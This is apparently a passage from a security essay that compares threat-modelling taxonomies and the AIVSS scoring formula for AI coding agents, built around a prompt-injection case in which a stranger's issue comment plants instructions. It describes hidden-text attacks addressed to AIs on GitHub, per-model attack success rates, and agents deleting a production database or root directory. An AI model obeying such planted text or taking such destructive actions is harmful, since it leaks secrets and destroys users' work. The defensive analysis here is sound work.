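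The operating-system checklist has the best coverage, but the test is biased towards it because the false-time case comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. Without that case, its coverage is about equal to that of the Top 10. The checklist also requires an analyst to go through 116 mechanisms, most of them irrelevant to issue 745. It covers the planted instruction only indirectly, because Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor and exclude its failure to separate instructions from data from their map. They class indirect prompt injection as untrusted input that hijacks a program's control flow, which leads the analyst to ask what privileges that input gets.

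The methods differ more on consistency. STRIDE puts the leaked key under information disclosure whatever caused the leak. The Top 10 has no entry for leaked data, so the analyst has to classify the leak by how it happened, and at least three entries fit. Classifying by cause has some value, because different causes need different repairs, but two teams could both find the leak and file it under different entries.

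The same problem occurs within OWASP, whose documents classify the destructive mistake in two different ways. The Top 10's launch post lists a coding agent's deletion of a production database under rogue agents. OWASP's guide to scoring agent vulnerabilities uses the example of an agent that misreads an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the root directory, which it lists under tool misuse.

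The false time is the best test of whether a label leads to a useful control. If the analyst calls it spoofing, the natural remedy is authenticating the calendar tool, which proves who sent the date but not that the date is right. Vetting the supplier doesn't prove that either. A specific category helps here because the remedy is also specific. Only the checklist, which has a subsystem for time, leads the analyst directly to the simple solution of reading the machine's own clock.

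### STRIDE with an untrusted model

Defenders of STRIDE can argue that its categories fit agents well and only the diagram needs to change, and the table supports them. STRIDE clearly leads the analyst to one of the five cases, the leaked key, with the ordinary diagram, and to four when the model is drawn as an untrusted process. The fifth, the false time, fits if the analyst stretches "tampering" a little.

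Drawing the model this way has precedent. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, recommended treating language models as potential threat actors. In one of its examples, a model summarises forum comments, and an attacker posts text in the thread to make it misbehave. This example is very close to issue 745 and dates from before coding agents were common.

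However, the recommendation to deny the model any asset that designers wouldn't give an attacker is hard to follow literally. The developer would never give the stranger a shell on her machine, but her agent can't test a bug report without one. She has to give an untrusted process considerable power and then restrict how it uses that power, and STRIDE doesn't help her decide what the restrictions should be.

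The redrawn diagram also contributes more than the six categories do. An analyst who assumes that the model may request anything will examine the notes, the key file and the project folder using almost any list of threats. The defence therefore succeeds, but it mainly supports drawing the model as untrusted, which would also help users of MAESTRO or the Top 10.

### Published comparisons and mappings

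Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, classify the threats to an assistant with five tools, including a shell and a database. They use two methods: MAESTRO, which Huang wrote, and STRIDE-LM, a version of STRIDE that adds an attacker's movement from one system to the next. Their tool, TITO, scanned the assistant's source code and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It labelled each threat with a MAESTRO layer and a STRIDE-LM category.

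The most serious finding was a leaked API key, which the paper says any scanner would catch. The more interesting finding was a path from the user's message, through the model, to tools that ran without any permission check. A successful prompt injection would therefore give an attacker roughly the same access as a login to the machine. The paper concludes that STRIDE describes what can go wrong at one component, while MAESTRO explains how failures develop across components and over time.

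The scan is weak evidence for this claim, though the claim may be true. TITO's developers were testing their own tool, with no second analyst and no list of known threats to compare the results with. TITO's attack-path analysis and its MAESTRO labels are also separate options, and both were switched on, so the path analysis alone might have found the route to the shell.

Leath and Huang also apply the layer labels inconsistently. In one passage they put tool execution in layer 3, agent frameworks. In others they put a tool's interaction with its environment in layer 4, deployment and infrastructure. If MAESTRO's author can place the same thing in two layers, newcomers probably will too.

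Several documents map one taxonomy to another. Appendices in OWASP's scoring guide map its ten core risks to the Top 10 for agents and to MAESTRO's layers. A public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, labels each of its more than 7,000 entries with categories from both OWASP lists and from ATLAS. These mappings save work for a company that has used one scheme and needs to report in another.

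Two schemes can still differ after they have been mapped to each other. Untraceable agents are a core risk in the scoring guide but have no separate heading in the Top 10, and rogue agents have a heading only in the Top 10. The mappings also don't measure whether analysts agree. Truong-Le and colleagues measured agreement, but only among people who applied the same eight classes to written descriptions of attacks. A better test would be to give several teams the same agent but different methods, then compare the threats they list with the weaknesses that testers had found.

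### Scoring a vulnerability

None of the four methods says which of the five cases to deal with first. Security teams usually rank ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. OWASP's AIVSS, now at version 0.8, starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10-B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right)\cdot M$$

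$B$ is the CVSS score. $F$ is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor rates as 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. $T$ is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. $M$ is 1.00 with weak mitigation or none, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

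One of OWASP's own examples resembles the false note. A disgruntled employee poisons the database from which a public-relations agent retrieves documents, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8, which counts as Medium. The factors add up to 7.5, a demonstration exists and nothing mitigates the flaw, so the score is

$$5.8 + 4.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.97 = 8.86$$

OWASP rounds this to 8.9, at the top of the High band. (The stranger on issue 745 needs no inside access, so the CVSS score for the false note would differ.)

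Raters have considerable discretion. OWASP gives this agent the full point for self-modification because it retrieves poisoned documents, although the rubric reserves that point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Scoring the factor as zero would lower the result to 8.4.

The formula also narrows the range of scores. With the same factors and no mitigation, it simplifies to $7.275 + 0.2725B$, so a flaw with a CVSS score near zero still gets a final score of about 7.3, which is rated High. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven are rated Critical and three High, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the seven Critical risks share the top rank.

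Leath and Huang have a similar problem. They report that every agent with access to tools has critical findings, which is probably right but doesn't help a team decide what to do next.

Mitigation has the opposite effect. The assessor chooses one of three ratings for it, and a rating of strong multiplies the score by 0.67. Since the score is at most 10 before this step, the result cannot exceed 6.7, which is Medium, whatever the other inputs are. OWASP describes 0.67 as provisional and expects to adjust it when companies report how well their mitigations work.

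The inputs are more useful than the final score. In OWASP's example of a slowly manipulated assistant, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the final score is 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, because fixing the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk. An assessor can see this from the ten factors without calculating anything.

AIVSS is weakest on likelihood. The guide argues that assessments of agents have to shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the formula contains no probability. $T$ records whether an exploit exists, not how often it works. A model that is easy to manipulate can therefore get the same score as a robust one, unless the assessor counts the robust model's training as mitigation.

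The factor for non-determinism doesn't fill the gap. OWASP sets it to zero if the agent runs with a fixed random seed. In the memory example, this would reduce the score from 8.9 to 8.7, even though repeatable output doesn't protect against planted text.

OWASP's rankings are also hard to reconcile with each other. The scoring guide lists ten risks in descending order of severity, as judged by experts, and puts manipulation of goals and instructions last. The Top 10 for agents, which Auth0 says is also ranked, puts goal hijack first. This may be partly because a manipulated goal usually does its damage through a tool, and the guide ranks tool misuse first.

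### Incident data in the LLM Top 10

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, an older list that covers LLM software in general. According to the announcement (OWASP, 2026), it tested the experts' ranking for the first time against a record of incidents.

The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. According to Invicti, another security company, the list is still based mainly on the experts' vote, and the incidents are used to check it.

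The two sources agree best on excessive agency (giving a system more tools or permissions than it needs), which is now third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, takes this as a reason to start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. Prompt injection is still first, although the Infosecurity Magazine headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* suggests that relatively few cases are on record. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, and OWASP ranks it among the top threats by number of incidents.

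It seems reasonable that OWASP didn't base its decision on the incidents alone. A vulnerability database mostly contains flaws that people have found in named products and reported. If the stranger's comment fools one developer's agent, there may be no product flaw to report, and she may not notice the leak. A chatbot's false answer is often much easier to spot. The record also doesn't show how many sessions were at risk, so nobody can use the 6,639 incidents to calculate the chance that a given agent will have one.

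### From attack success to the chance of an incident

Attack success rates have the opposite gap. They describe what happens once an attack has reached the agent, but not how often one does. A rough estimate of the number of incidents per year needs both:

$$\text{incidents} = n \times a \times s \times d$$

Here $n$ is the number of items the agent reads in a year, $a$ is the share that contain an attack, $s$ is the attack success rate, and $d$ is the chance that no other control prevents the harm.

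Nakibly and Babo give a figure for $a$. They collected 142.7 million items from GitHub, including every public issue and pull request (a proposed code change) that people created from June to September 2026. The remaining items were a sample of earlier activity and of comments. They searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers and that addresses an AI. Two language models filtered the results, and the researchers reviewed what remained by hand. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Most of the other hidden text came from projects giving instructions to their own agents. The count is a lower bound because it excludes attacks in visible text, such as the comment on issue 745.

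Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the planted instruction. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, did so in eight attacks (19%). Each model gave one response per attack, and Nakibly and Babo say the results don't predict how often such attacks succeed in practice.

If the developer's agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and read 100 items a day from typical projects, it would meet a hidden attack about once in 90 years and obey one about once in 490 years, even if no other control helped. This is far too optimistic as a forecast, because it ignores visible attacks and assumes that attackers won't change their habits. But it shows that the 19% means little without an estimate of how often the agent meets hidden attacks.

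Projects also differ widely from the average. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects owned by six large technology companies. Gemini CLI alone received four between March and August. If an agent on that project had read all four and had a 19% chance of obeying each, the chance of at least one success would have been about 57%. The urgency of the risk therefore depends on how often a project is attacked, even for the same model with the same chance of obeying each attack.

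Attacks can also do harm when their success rate is zero. Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed none of the attacks, but it returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items. With the hidden text removed, it still gave no answer for six. A stranger who can't take over such an agent may still stop it from processing an issue, which would count as denial of service under STRIDE.

Attack success rates don't apply to the destructive mistake because it involves no attacker. The risk depends on how often the agent makes such a mistake in ordinary work, and it could make one in any session. If an agent deleted something important once in 10,000 sessions and the developer ran 5,000 sessions a year, she would lose work about every two years. This rate is invented, but it would have to be more than 200 times lower for the mistake to be as rare as a successful hidden attack in the estimate above.

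On a small project, the developer might do best to start with backups and a limit on what the agent can delete. The maintainers of Gemini CLI have more reason to start with Nakibly and Babo's main recommendation, to give agents that read issues no secrets or write access they don't need. That would protect the token even from an attack that no taxonomy lists.
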